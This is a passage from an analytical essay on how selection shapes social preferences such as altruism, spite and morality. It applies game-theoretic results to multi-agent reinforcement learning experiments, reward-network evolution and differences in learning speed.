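| 0.25 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 0.308 | 0.118 |
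| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.286 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Payoffs rise with assortment in both games. Assortment makes firms produce less and teammates work harder, because those actions give the highest payoffs when both sides take them. Making objectives visible had opposite effects on payoffs in the two games, since it led teammates to altruism and firms to spite.

### Where morality and altruism part

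The moral objective differs from altruism, even though σ matches a care weight in the externality game. The stag hunt shows the difference, because even a full altruist hunts hare if it is sure its partner will.

A moral agent may hunt stag even if it expects its partner to hunt hare. If a shared stag is worth 2, hunting stag beside a hare hunter contributes 0 to the first term of the agent's objective and 2σ to the second, while hunting hare gives it a total of 1. If σ is above one half, the agent hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do, and the hare-hunting equilibrium disappears. If σ is below one half, both pure equilibria remain.

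Alger uses this game to show that altruism can be unstable where morality is stable. When σ = 1/4 and residents have a care weight of 1/4, one of their equilibria is to hunt stag with probability 0.4, which earns them 0.92 on average. A few mutants that always hunt stag would earn 1.1, because a quarter of their partners are fellow mutants who also hunt stag. Altruism is therefore unstable under a definition that requires residents to out-earn mutants in every equilibrium. Moral agents don't have the mixed equilibrium, because their objective makes always hunting stag or always hunting hare better than mixing the two.

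An ordinary reinforcement learner wouldn't acquire the moral objective just by playing with copies of itself. While it updates its policy, it usually treats its partner's behaviour as part of the environment, so in the prisoner's dilemma it learns that defecting yields 1 more. For it to acquire the objective, the term π(x, x) has to be in its reward or in the slower process that selects its reward. This distinction helps explain one of the DeepMind results below.

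### When agents choose their partners

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), σ results from the agents' own decisions instead of being fixed by the matching system, as it has been so far. A pairing lasts only if each agent is doing the best it can with its current partner and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners and play together. Partners can also use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide who takes which role.

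In the first case, agents can see each other's types. Selfish agents can lose because they may be stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. Agents that want only to maximise the pair's total payoff (a care weight of 1) can lose because they are indifferent to how that total is divided. In the hawk-dove game, if such an agent meets a selfish one that takes the whole prize of 4, the total is the same as if they had shared it. The efficient agent therefore has no reason to leave this outcome, and it keeps earning 0 while its partner earns 4.

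Wang and Wu report that every fixed mixture of selfishness and concern for the total does worse than a competitor in at least one game. The two classes of objectives that do prevail rank goals instead of averaging them.

The *morally constrained selfish* agent puts efficient play first and, among efficient outcomes, maximises its own payoff. If it earns 0 in the hawk-dove game, it can leave with another agent of its type and toss a coin for the prize, for an average of 2 each. The *parochial efficient* agent values only interactions with its own type and maximises the total payoff in them. It leaves every mixed pair when it can, so the population sorts itself by type without a designer.

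Only the parochial type keeps its advantage when objectives are hidden. Agents then see public labels and know the mix of types within each label. A morally constrained selfish agent may find it too risky to propose a fair deal to a stranger, because other types might accept and then behave differently. This risk doesn't deter a parochial agent, which gets nothing from other types anyway and can only gain from finding its own. In every stable outcome, matching is then perfectly assortative by label, and play is efficient within any label that might contain parochial agents.

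This result is more favourable to cooperation than Alger and Weibull's because it requires no initial assortment. But the analysis describes stable outcomes and gives only a heuristic account of how a population would reach one. It also assumes that finding a new partner takes no time or effort. Applying the result to AI agents is also difficult in practice, because an objective that depends on the partner's hidden type can train a learner only if the training system has access to that type and computes the reward from it.

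### Ranking in a small population

In a large population, a mutant has almost no effect on the average score of the others, but in a small one it can raise its rank by lowering their scores. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended Maynard Smith's concept of stability to finite populations, where this effect on others' scores matters.

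Suppose N agents meet in random pairs and one of them is a mutant. The mutant always meets a resident, because it can't meet itself. Each resident meets the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1). If the mutant lowers its partner's payoff by one unit, the average resident therefore loses 1/(N − 1). To get ahead of the residents, the mutant should maximise

own payoff − partner's payoff / (N − 1)

That is an ordinary objective with a care weight of

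α = −1 / (N − 1)

The weight is −0.02 for 50 agents, −0.25 for 5, and −1 for 2. With two agents, only the difference between their scores matters, so every game becomes one of pure conflict.

As the previous section showed, a mutant in a small population can also shift the average behaviour that the residents adapt to. This doesn't change the weight at which selection stops. When all residents adjust together, they and the mutant both meet the adjusted behaviour, so the comparison between them still depends only on the gap between the mutant's action and the residents'.

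Among five firms with k = −1, the resulting spite lowers each firm's payoff from 0.111 to 0.099. With two firms, each sells 0.5 and earns nothing. Teams also lose, because an agent can hurt its partner's score by slacking. Their payoff falls from 0.444 to 0.426 with five agents and to 0.375 with two.

The effect is more drastic in the hawk-dove game. Five agents that always fight earn −1 each. If one of them yields instead, it earns 0, but its opponent takes a prize of 4. Each fighter meets the yielding agent a quarter of the time, so the fighters now average 0.25. The yielding agent has raised its own score but now ranks last. In a population of 50, residents would fight with probability 0.694 and earn 0.553 on average, fairly close to the large-population values of 0.667 for both.

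Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to small sets of players such as neighbouring countries. They found that evolutionarily stable preferences widen the range of peaceful divisions that players reject in favour of violent conflict. Contests in which more effort improves the chance of winning a prize show the same pattern. If two agents compete for a prize of 4 and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, two selfish agents each exert effort worth 1, while two agents that care only about the difference in scores each exert effort worth 2, which together equals the value of the prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that players who must also decide whether to pay to enter do so more often and exert more effort under finite-population stability than in a Nash equilibrium, and that their combined spending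 can exceed the prize.

In a training system, the effective N depends on how much an agent's co-players overlap with the agents it has to outscore, so it can differ from the population size. If a program has two agents play each other and replaces the lower scorer with a copy of the other, N is effectively 2, even in a population of thousands. If it compares each agent with others that the agent seldom plays, hurting a co-player brings almost no advantage. Large models are expensive to train in parallel, so developers may be tempted to use small populations or head-to-head tournaments. Both favour spite unless co-players cannot affect each other's scores.

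### Combining matching, ranking and visibility

Visible objectives add the commitment effect to all this. A mutant with a slightly higher care weight acts differently towards residents, and they respond by R′, the reaction slope. When two mutants meet, each changes its own action and also responds to the other's change. Take the case where a mutant raises its action against a resident by one unit. Measured in units of what the partner's action is worth, its payoff against a resident changes by R′ − α, and its payoff against another mutant by (1 − α)(1 + R′). Selection stops when

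(1 − σ)(R′ − α) + σ(1 − α)(1 + R′) = 0

which simplifies to

α* = (R′ + σ) / (1 + σR′)

With random matching this reduces to α = R′, and with no reaction it reduces to α = σ. For values in between, it agrees with a rule Alger gives for visible objectives, that the stable care weight lies above σ for complements and below σ for substitutes. The same calculation for a ranked population of N agents gives the same formula with −1/(N − 1) in place of σ, so being ranked in a small population acts like negative assortment.

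Here are the stable care weights in the externality game:

| Matching and ranking | Hidden objectives | Visible, team (k = 1/2) | Visible, firms (k = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large population, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.589 | −0.179 |
| Large population, random matching | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| 50 agents, random matching | −0.020 | 0.309 | −0.345 |
| 5 agents, random matching | −0.25 | 0 | −0.479 |
| 2 agents | −1 | −1 | −1 |

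In the team of visible agents, ranking agents within a population of five exactly cancels the reward for altruism. An altruist with a care weight of 1/3 can invade a large selfish population, even though it earns 0.446 and its selfish partner earns 0.465. In a population of five, each selfish agent is paired with the altruist a quarter of the time, so the selfish agents average 0.450, which is more than the altruist earns.

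With assortment of 0.25, firms would evolve concern for each other if their objectives were hidden. If their objectives were visible, they would evolve spite, because the commitment effect would outweigh the effect of assortment.

Small groups often produce assortment and local competition together. Alger (2024), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Other-regard*, presents a model, developed with Weibull and the biologist Laurent Lehmann, of a population divided into many groups. Offspring move to another group with probability m and then compete for places. Relatives stay together if few offspring leave, which raises σ. But neighbours then also compete for the same places, and a number λ measures how much a neighbour's success reduces an agent's own. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours the objective

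(1 − σ)[π(x, y) − λπ(y, x)] + σ(1 − λ)π(x, x)

This combines the moral term with spite towards the partner if λ is positive, or altruism if it is negative.

In the simplest case, groups have two members and no adult survives into the next generation. Alger's formulas then give σ and λ the same value, (1 − m)²/[2 − (1 − m)²], which is 1/7 if half the offspring migrate. The two effects cancel in games with smooth payoffs, so residents act as selfish agents would. Keeping copies of an agent together in small groups might therefore not increase cooperation if those copies also compete with each other for places.

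But if each group goes to war with probability ρ and groups with higher payoffs tend to win, λ turns negative for the same groups once ρ exceeds 1/4. A neighbour's success is then useful because it helps the group survive.

Some evidence suggests that human preferences have this mixed form. Boris van Leeuwen and Alger had people play 18 versions of trust, ultimatum and sequential prisoner's dilemma games. Alger reports that most participants' choices fit a combination of self-interest, a partly Kantian concern, and either altruism or spite. We can't tell from these choices whether group structure in the human past produced this combination.

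### DeepMind's evolved reward networks

The 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used two-timescale training (described in the first section), tested several of these ideas with deep reinforcement learners. In both of its games, short-sighted selfishness leaves the group worse off. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and they stop growing back once all the nearby apples are gone. An agent gains by picking quickly, but overpicking destroys the group's supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, and cleaning earns no reward. Each apple gives a reward of 1. Agents can also tag one another, which subtracts 1 from the tagger's reward and 50 from the target's.

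A network with two hidden units computed each agent's internal reward from the players' success, measured in one of two ways. The *retrospective* version used a running total of each player's recent game rewards, which decayed by 2.5 percent per step. The *prospective* version used the estimate of future rewards from each player's value network. The reward networks could in principle learn altruism, spite or a dislike of inequality.

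The researchers varied two things, one of which was how players were matched. Random matching drew players uniformly from the population. *Assortative matchmaking* ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, an agent's cooperativeness was the number of steps it spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it had earned less than its group's average.

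The other difference was whether each agent had its own reward network or all agents shared one. With *individual* networks, each agent was selected on its own game reward. With a *shared* network, the program drew one reward network for each episode from a separate population and gave it to all five players. It still selected policy networks on individual returns, but it selected reward networks on the group's total return.

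Wang and colleagues state figures for the baseline and plot the other returns as learning curves. The results below are group totals per episode, using the retrospective version where there was a reward network:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| Individual | Random | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
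| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as individual networks with assortative matching | As high as individual networks with assortative matching |

Agents in Harvest get 400 if they all collect apples as fast as they can. The best conditions did about as well as a reward function that Edward Hughes and colleagues designed by hand in 2018, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others.

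The failure of individual networks under random matching fits the theory for hidden objectives. Partners changed every episode and couldn't read each other's reward weights, so an agent's objective could have little effect on how others treated it. Schaffer's effect was probably negligible, since a population of 50 implies a care weight of only −0.02. The moderate improvement in Harvest could reflect self-interest rather than altruism. An agent that leaves apples to regrow may eat some of them itself later, and an internal reward can teach a short-sighted learner to wait.

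Assortative matching placed cooperative agents together, but this had no benefit without a reward network. Without one, all agents had the same selfish objective, so matching could not favour one objective over another. Agents did inherit different policies, but each kept adjusting its policy towards its own reward, which presumably erased any cooperative behaviour it had inherited. With individual reward networks, a tendency to value others' rewards could survive learning and benefit from matching with other cooperative agents.

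The matchmaker's measures of cooperation were cruder than the theory's σ. They sorted agents by behaviour, and an agent in Harvest could earn less than its group either because it was restrained or because it was bad at finding apples. The measure in Cleanup was harder to fake because an agent had to clean to score well on it. But it covered only the last episode, so an agent could clean in one episode to get into a good group and free-ride in the next. Wang and colleagues note that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available in such environments, which is why they developed the shared network.

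### What sharing a reward network assumes

When an agent and its four co-players share one reward network, σ is 1 for objectives. Selfish and helpful networks are never in the same group, so the networks that spread are those that do best when everyone in the group has them, as the theory predicts for full assortment.

All five players have the same reward network, so the group's total return is five times their average return. Scoring reward networks on either quantity would rank them the same way. The result therefore comes mainly from grouping copies of the same objective, rather than from switching from individual to collective scores.

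The experiment does not separate the effect of sharing reward networks between players from the effect of evolving those networks separately from the policies. Only the shared networks evolved separately, which was meant to stop reward weights from spreading through a lucky pairing with a good policy. The experiment had no condition in which reward networks evolved separately but each player had a different one, which would have shown how much the separate evolution contributed.

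The method also assumes that one designer assigns objectives to every player in a group, knows every player's game reward, and wants the whole group to do well. That is realistic when one developer trains a team, but much less so when agents compete on behalf of different owners, who have no reason to accept a common reward network. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed perfect knowledge of other agents' rewards, and they suggest studying noise and deception next.

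The prospective version did worse than the retrospective one and was less stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reward networks become useful only after agents have learned to estimate future reward well. The prospective version performed very well when they let training gradients pass between agents, but the agents were then no longer learning separately.

Total return hides differences in how players behaved in Harvest. Players without reward networks stripped the apples extremely quickly. Retrospective shared networks produced very equal returns, while individual or prospective networks led to more tagging, which took 50 from a player's score with each hit. In Cleanup, equality varied more and tended to be lower, even when the group did well, which makes sense because some players have to clean while others eat.

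The evolved weights also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two final-layer weights was close to zero, and the researchers think this means agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. They suggest that agents there needed a more complex objective to keep others from overexploiting the apples. A designer who chose one care weight for both games would probably have missed this difference.

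### Rewards evolved for winning

Wang and colleagues took their training framework from earlier DeepMind work by Max Jaderberg and colleagues (final version published in 2019), who trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a first-person video game. Those agents also evolved their own internal rewards for game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and selection depended on winning.

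The two sets of evolved rewards solve different problems. Winning a match is a rare signal that comes long after the moves that led to it, so a reward for picking up the flag helps an agent learn sooner. Singh's thirst penalty worked similarly. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier work as remapping environment events into a denser reward, and their own as evolving rewards over social features to address a conflict between individual and group.

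Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so they have little conflict of that kind, while opposing teams are in total conflict because one side's win is the other's loss. Selection for winning therefore already gives opponents a weight of −1 and teammates a common interest. An internal reward can help an agent pursue those goals, but the experiment can't show whether selection would produce altruism or spite in a game whose rules don't already favor one or the other.

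### Recent work on social reward weights

Recent experiments have continued to use Harvest and Cleanup, but with a different kind of selection. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the assumption that agents know each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate what it would have earned by doing what it sees other agents do. It uses these estimates in a social term, such as a bonus for the others' average success or a penalty for inequality.

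Agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room, a game in which some agents must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that others can leave and receive a reward of 10. In Cleanup, they produced about as much as agents with access to the true rewards. In Harvest, they fell further behind, partly because the reward model was harder to learn.

The researchers tuned the weights of the social terms by search, usually with three training runs per candidate. They chose the best settings once by the group's total return and once by *Nash welfare*, a measure based on the geometric mean that falls sharply if any agent gets very little. They did not select on individual payoff. They then trained the chosen settings from scratch in eight new runs.

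The choice of criterion made a large difference. In five-player Cleanup, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced the highest total, 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, the poorest earned nothing, and Nash welfare was 70. Inequality-averse agents that used their own estimates produced about 12 percent less, but their Nash welfare was 270, and each agent took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

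If Mohamed and colleagues had instead copied the individuals with the highest returns, they would have copied the benevolent agents that ate and discarded the ones that cleaned. Since benevolent agents can end up in either role, this ranking might at first select mostly for luck. Over time it would probably favour any mutation that made an agent less willing to clean.

Inequality aversion can also produce something close to spite, because an agent penalized for being behind can improve its objective by lowering the scores of those ahead of it. In Harvest, where agents can fire at each other, inequality-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total return was −1,935.

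Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in a social network and added the weighted rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own. Some agents cared about all their direct neighbours, others about neighbours who also knew each other, and others about neighbours on the shortest route to the best-connected agent. These preferences changed how often agents fired in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. The researchers set the weights themselves and did not select among the preferences, so the study shows only how social objectives affect learned behaviour.

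The simulation in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) comes closer to individual selection. Its creatures need energy to live, and they inherit the coefficients of their reward function from their mothers. There is no explicit fitness score. Creatures that run out of energy die, and those that survive can reproduce. The population learned to abandon a behaviour that its rewards initially encouraged but that harmed its survival. But mothers also adjust the coefficients based on their own experience before passing them on, and the creatures learn their behaviour collectively. The change in rewards therefore results from learning as well as selection, and it doesn't show which objectives individual survival alone would have favoured.

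## Differences in learning speed

The theory so far mostly assumes that agents finish learning before selection acts on them, and that all agents learn equally well. Both assumptions can fail in training systems, where selection may act while agents are still adjusting to each other, and one agent may learn faster or more reliably than its partner. An agent with memory can also adapt to its partner within one episode, while training changes its weights over thousands of episodes.

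The speed of learning relative to selection determines whether an agent's score reflects settled play. A difference in learning speed between two agents affects which one concedes. When agents adapt within an episode, training can find policies that influence a partner before the episode ends.

### When learning is much faster than selection

Most stability results compare objectives only after behaviour has settled. *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 2001) instead follows learning and selection over time. In its model, a large population plays a game with two actions, and each agent's objective is its material payoff plus a fixed personal bias towards one of the actions. Agents learn how the population behaves as a whole, but not one another's objectives. Biases that lead to the action with the higher material payoff become more common. Whenever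 the mix of biases changes, agents immediately switch actions and restore equilibrium.

Because the model assumes that learning is instant, it can ignore half-finished learning. The mix of biases determines behaviour and therefore payoffs, so the model only has to track the biases. Sandholm also analysed a version in which learning is a finite number of times faster than selection. This version approaches the instant one as that number grows.

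In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury of 6, fighting pays 2 − 3x more than yielding when a share x of the population fights. Suppose biases towards fighting are spread evenly between −3 and 3. In equilibrium, agents with a bias above −1/3 fight. They make up 5/9 of the population and earn 1/3 more than the others, so selection makes their biases more common. But fighting pays less as it spreads, and agents who were barely willing to fight start to yield. Sandholm's formula for the resulting speed is

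v / (1 − L·f)

Here v is the speed at which fighting would spread if agents inherited actions instead of biases. L is the change in an action's relative payoff as more agents take it, and f is the density of agents who are indifferent between the two actions. In this example L is −3 and f is 1/6, so fighting spreads at two thirds of v.

In the long run, no bias dies out, and two thirds of the agents fight. These are exactly the agents with a positive bias. The same share would fight in a selfish population, even though almost none of the agents here are selfish.

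In coordination games such as the stag hunt, L is positive, so agents who switch speed up the change instead of slowing it. When f reaches 1/L, the formula gives an infinite speed and behaviour jumps.

A simplified stag hunt shows how this happens. Suppose 25 percent of agents always hunt stag and 55 percent always hunt hare. The other 20 percent have a mild bias of 0.2 towards stag, so they hunt it as long as at least 40 percent of the population does. At first, 45 percent hunt stag and get an average payoff of 0.9, while hare hunters get 1, so selection slowly reduces the share of stag hunters. When that share drops below 40 percent, the mildly biased agents all switch to hare, and it falls at once to about 22 percent. Because the objectives changed only gradually, a developer who watched behaviour alone would have had little warning of the sudden drop.

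Very fast learning also doesn't determine which equilibrium agents reach when there are several, so Sandholm had to add two rules to his model. The first is that the population starts in an equilibrium that survives small disturbances. The second is that if that equilibrium disappears, behaviour moves to the next stable one in the direction agents are already switching.

The slow process may not settle either. *Cyclical behavior of evolutionary dynamics in coordination games with changing payoffs* (2021) models a population in which payoffs, or preferences, change slowly in response to what agents do. The agents benefit from acting alike, but a common behaviour gradually reduces its own payoff, so the population can cycle.

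### Scoring agents too early

Early scores can favour a different objective from later ones. In the two-firm market, a spiteful newcomer with a care weight of −1/3 at first earns less than selfish firms earn with each other, because its rival has not yet cut output, so selection on the early score would remove spite. After the rival's first cut, the newcomer already earns more than the selfish firms (0.119 against 0.111), and selection on scores from then on would spread spite.

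The firm's early payoff is what it would earn if its objective were hidden. The effect of early scoring can therefore be estimated by assuming that each agent's own behaviour settles at once, while partners start from the residents' usual action and respond only partway through the scored period. The share of the period that remains after they respond then has the same effect as observability p. If partners take half the period to respond, the stable care weights are the same as at p = 0.5. The firms are then less spiteful and earn more than they would if scoring began only after partners had responded, while the teammates are less altruistic and earn less.

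Early scoring can also favour objectives that are quick to learn. An agent whose objective leads to a simple policy may learn that policy while others are still exploring, and selection would then copy the objective even if it does worse once the agents' policies have settled. The four-million-step wait in DeepMind's reward-network experiment was a precaution against such errors, but a wait that long means each round of selection requires a lot of training.

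### Slow leaders and fast followers

When two agents learn at different speeds, the slower one can gain an advantage similar to that of moving first. If it rarely changes its action and its partner adapts fully between changes, the partner is in effect responding to a move already made. Economists call the agent that moves first the *leader* and the one that responds the *follower*.

In the externality game with m = 1, a selfish follower responds to the leader's action a_L by choosing (1 + k·a_L)/2. If the leader takes this response into account, its best action is

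a_L = (2 + k) / (4 − 2k²)

The results for two selfish agents are as follows:

| | Firms (k = −1): action | Firms: payoff | Team (k = 1/2): action | Team: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adapt at the same speed | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Leader | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.446 |
| Follower | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.679 | 0.460 |

The firms' outputs and profits are the same as when one owner paid its manager a sales bonus of 0.25 per unit. Slow learning can therefore produce the same commitment as a distorted objective. In the market, the leader gains at the follower's expense. In the team, both earn more than they would at equal speeds, but the follower gains more because the leader puts in the extra effort.

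Selection on learning speed would have different effects in the two games. Suppose agents can only be slow or fast, and two agents of the same speed end up at the equal-speed outcome. Slow firms then take over, because a slow firm earns more than a fast one whatever its rival's speed. Once all firms are slow, none has a faster rival to follow it, and profits return to 0.111. In the team game, an agent does better when its speed differs from its teammate's, so the population settles at about 11 percent slow agents.

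A slow learner becomes a leader only if it judges each action by its results after its partner adapts, either through planning or because its algorithm compares averages over long trials. If it treats its partner's current action as fixed, it will still reach the equal-speed outcome. From that outcome, a firm that sells 0.01 more immediately loses 0.0001, so an agent that considers only this loss returns to its old output. If it keeps the new output until its rival has responded, it earns 0.0016 more than before.

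Two agents that both try to lead can harm each other. If both firms sell 0.5 and neither gives way, they both earn nothing.

### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied a related advantage of slowness between species. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. *The Red King Effect* adds that population structure magnifies this advantage. The name is a play on the *Red Queen effect*, in which species must keep evolving quickly to avoid falling behind, as when a predator has to keep up with its prey (University of Washington, *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand*, 2002).

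This differs from the leader's advantage because neither species has to anticipate the other's response. The two species can divide the benefits in many stable ways, and their relative speed of evolution helps determine which one they reach, as Bergstrom and Lachmann explain in a later chapter.

In a hawk-dove game between two populations, differences in learning speed can determine which equilibrium they reach. Each population does best if its own members fight and the other's yield. With a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −6, fighting is the better choice only while fewer than two thirds of the other population fight. If one population evolves much faster, it adapts to the slow population's starting mix before that mix can change. If more than two thirds of the slow population start as fighters, the fast population learns to yield, and the slow population wins every prize from then on.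 If fewer start as fighters, the fast population becomes all fighters and the slow one has to yield.

If every starting mix is equally likely, the slow population wins one third of the time in this game. If the injury is 12 instead of 6, fighting is the better choice only while fewer than one third of the other population fight, so the slow population wins two thirds of the time. Slowness is therefore an advantage in this game only if the injury is more than twice the prize.

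The faster side can also win in other models. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that rewards, unequal payoffs and unequal numbers of partners can each switch the advantage from one side to the other.

### Noisy learners

Agents can also differ in how reliably they learn. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) treated payoff sensitivity, β, as an inherited trait and asked which values selection favours. Their agents all pursue their own material payoff, so selection acts on the learning rule, not the objective.

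In their main model, two agents play the same game many times. At each step, one randomly chosen agent compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that it would have got from its other action, given what its partner did. It switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(π′ − π)])

An agent switches half the time regardless of the payoffs if β is zero, and nearly always chooses the action with the higher payoff if β is very large. A low β therefore makes an agent more erratic without changing how often it can revise its action.

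This process eventually visits each combination of actions with a fixed frequency, which gives each agent an average payoff. Couto and colleagues compared β values of 2 and 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, and 2 and 16 in a snowdrift (hawk-dove) game. Their snowdrift game pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for cooperating alone, 1.5 for defecting alone and nothing for mutual defection. The rule gives the following average payoffs, using the payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0 from earlier sections for the prisoner's dilemma:

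| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma, β of 2 or 5 | Snowdrift, β of 2 or 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy agent with a noisy partner | 0.119 | 0.618 |
| Noisy agent with a sensitive partner | −0.106 | 0.735 |
| Sensitive agent with a noisy partner | 0.232 | 0.628 |
| Sensitive agent with a sensitive partner | 0.007 | 0.727 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the sensitive agent always does better than the noisy one because it makes fewer mistakes, and a mistake in this game means cooperating. Selection on the quality of learning therefore has the same structure as the game, because sensitive agents can replace noisy ones even though they earn much less with each other than noisy agents do.

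In the snowdrift game, the noisy agent does better against a sensitive partner. When the noisy agent cooperates and its partner defects, it earns 0.1 and would earn 0 by defecting. This difference is so small that an agent with a β of 2 still switches to defection 45 percent of the time when it revises its action. Both agents are then defecting, and the sensitive partner will probably switch to cooperation if it revises next. If it does, the noisy agent earns 1.5. The noisy agent is less likely to leave this outcome by mistake because switching would lower its payoff to 1, and it switches only 27 percent of the time when it revises.

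When the sensitive agent cooperates and its partner defects, it switches only 17 percent of the time, so it rarely makes the mistake that would end the outcome that is worse for it. As a result, the pair spends about 42 percent of the time in the noisy agent's preferred outcome and 35 percent in the sensitive agent's. The noisy agent gains because its errors put pressure on a partner that responds reliably. Couto and colleagues note the parallel with the Red King effect.

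Two noisy agents do badly together because they often both defect or both cooperate when different actions would yield a higher payoff. Each type therefore has an advantage when paired with the other type. If these were the only two possible values of β, the population would settle at about 45 percent noisy agents.

### Where selection takes payoff sensitivity

When β could take any value, Couto and colleagues started their simulated populations at β = 0 and let β evolve in small steps. They used 10,000 agents for the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and 20,000 for the stag hunt. They based selection on average payoffs over the whole learning process, which assumes that learning is much faster than selection.

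In the prisoner's dilemma, β kept increasing and the population's average payoff fell. In the snowdrift game, β stopped at 5.58, where neither slightly noisier nor slightly more sensitive mutants could invade. At that value, agents earn about 0.631 each, slightly less than the 0.65 they would get by acting at random and well below the 0.8 that two perfectly sensitive learners would average. Noise helps an individual agent claim the better role, but the resulting mistakes lower the population's average payoff.

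In the stag hunt, β approached 3.01, and the population then split into a very noisy group that chose almost at random and a very sensitive group that responded well to its partners. Two sensitive learners usually end up hunting hare in this game, but a noisy partner sometimes hunts stag by chance, which gives a sensitive agent a reason to join in. The split raised average payoffs.

Couto and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the full range of two-player, two-action games. Several regularities emerged:

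- Most versions of the prisoner's dilemma favour ever more sensitive learners. The exceptions are games in which defecting on a cooperator brings only a small gain. Occasional cooperation can then make the partner cooperate more often, which favours some noise.
- In snowdrift games, β stops at a finite value if an agent gains less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting on a cooperator. This includes the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury of 6. It also stops in some games where cooperating alone pays more than defecting alone.
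- In stag hunts, the population splits only if hunting hare is the safer choice against an unpredictable partner. Otherwise β keeps increasing, and everyone benefits.

The model has no penalty for complex or careful learning, so the result does not depend on one. Public goods games with groups of three produced the same three patterns as games between pairs. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning. The details differed considerably, but under every rule they found some games in which selection stopped at a finite sensitivity, most often games with several equilibria.

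The switching rule multiplies payoff differences by β, so doubling all of an agent's rewards has the same effect as doubling β. The agent still ranks outcomes in the same order, but it learns more reliably. Selection might therefore change the size of reward weights because it favours more or less noise in learning, even if it favours no change in the agent's objectives. This would not happen in training algorithms that rescale rewards to a standard size.

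### Unequal learning rates in a large population

A difference in speed or reliability mainly affects how the agents divide the payoff in the two-agent examples, but in a large population it can determine whether anyone cooperates. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. Cooperating subtracted 0.5 from an agent's payoff and added 1 to its partner's.

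Each agent's strategy consisted of its *reciprocity*, the probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and its *forgiveness*, the probability of cooperating after its partner defected. These probabilities started at random values and always stayed between 0.001 and 0.999. At each step, every agent changed its strategy in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest. Its learning rate determined the size of the change.

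When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in nearly complete defection, with payoffs close to zero. When learning rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, still averaging 0.2, the population approached *generous tit-for-tat*. Agents with this strategy almost always return cooperation and forgive a defection about half the time. At the endpoint they earn 0.499 per round, very close to the maximum.

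If an agent cooperates more often, its partner's rate of cooperation changes by r times as much, where r is the partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. In this game, each unit of extra cooperation directly lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and adds r through the partner's response, so cooperating more benefits the agent only if r is above 0.5.

In the starting population, most partners respond too weakly to cooperation for it to raise an agent's payoff. Agents therefore lower both their reciprocity and their forgiveness, and the fast learners soon defect almost all the time. An agent's reciprocity then hardly affects its payoff, because it has few chances to return cooperation, but its forgiveness still lowers its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, agents reduce their forgiveness 999 times as fast as their reciprocity. The slow learners have changed little by this point,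 so those that started with high reciprocity lose their forgiveness but keep most of their reciprocity.

Every simulated population went through a phase in which no agent forgave. If enough highly reciprocal agents remained, cooperating with them became advantageous. Other agents became more reciprocal in response, which made cooperation even more advantageous, and forgiveness returned later. With equal learning rates, too little reciprocity remained for this to happen.

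Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates during the unforgiving phase. Populations that had reached this phase with unequal rates still became cooperative when all agents then got the same low rate, while those that had reached it with equal rates still ended in defection when they then got unequal ones. The unequal rates mattered because they had preserved reciprocity before this phase.

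Unequal learning rates also helped populations recover from disturbances. The researchers displaced random fractions of cooperative populations in 500 simulations per condition. Populations with unequal rates always returned to high reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did. In other simulations, cooperation became more common as its benefit increased and as learning rates varied more. Results were mixed in populations of 10 but nearly deterministic in populations of 1,000.

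Early scores can also mislead in the unforgiving phase. Two agents that return cooperation 90 percent of the time but forgive only 0.1 percent of defections cooperate with each other in about 1 percent of rounds. Their payoffs are almost as low as those of two pure defectors, but a population with enough such agents can recover.

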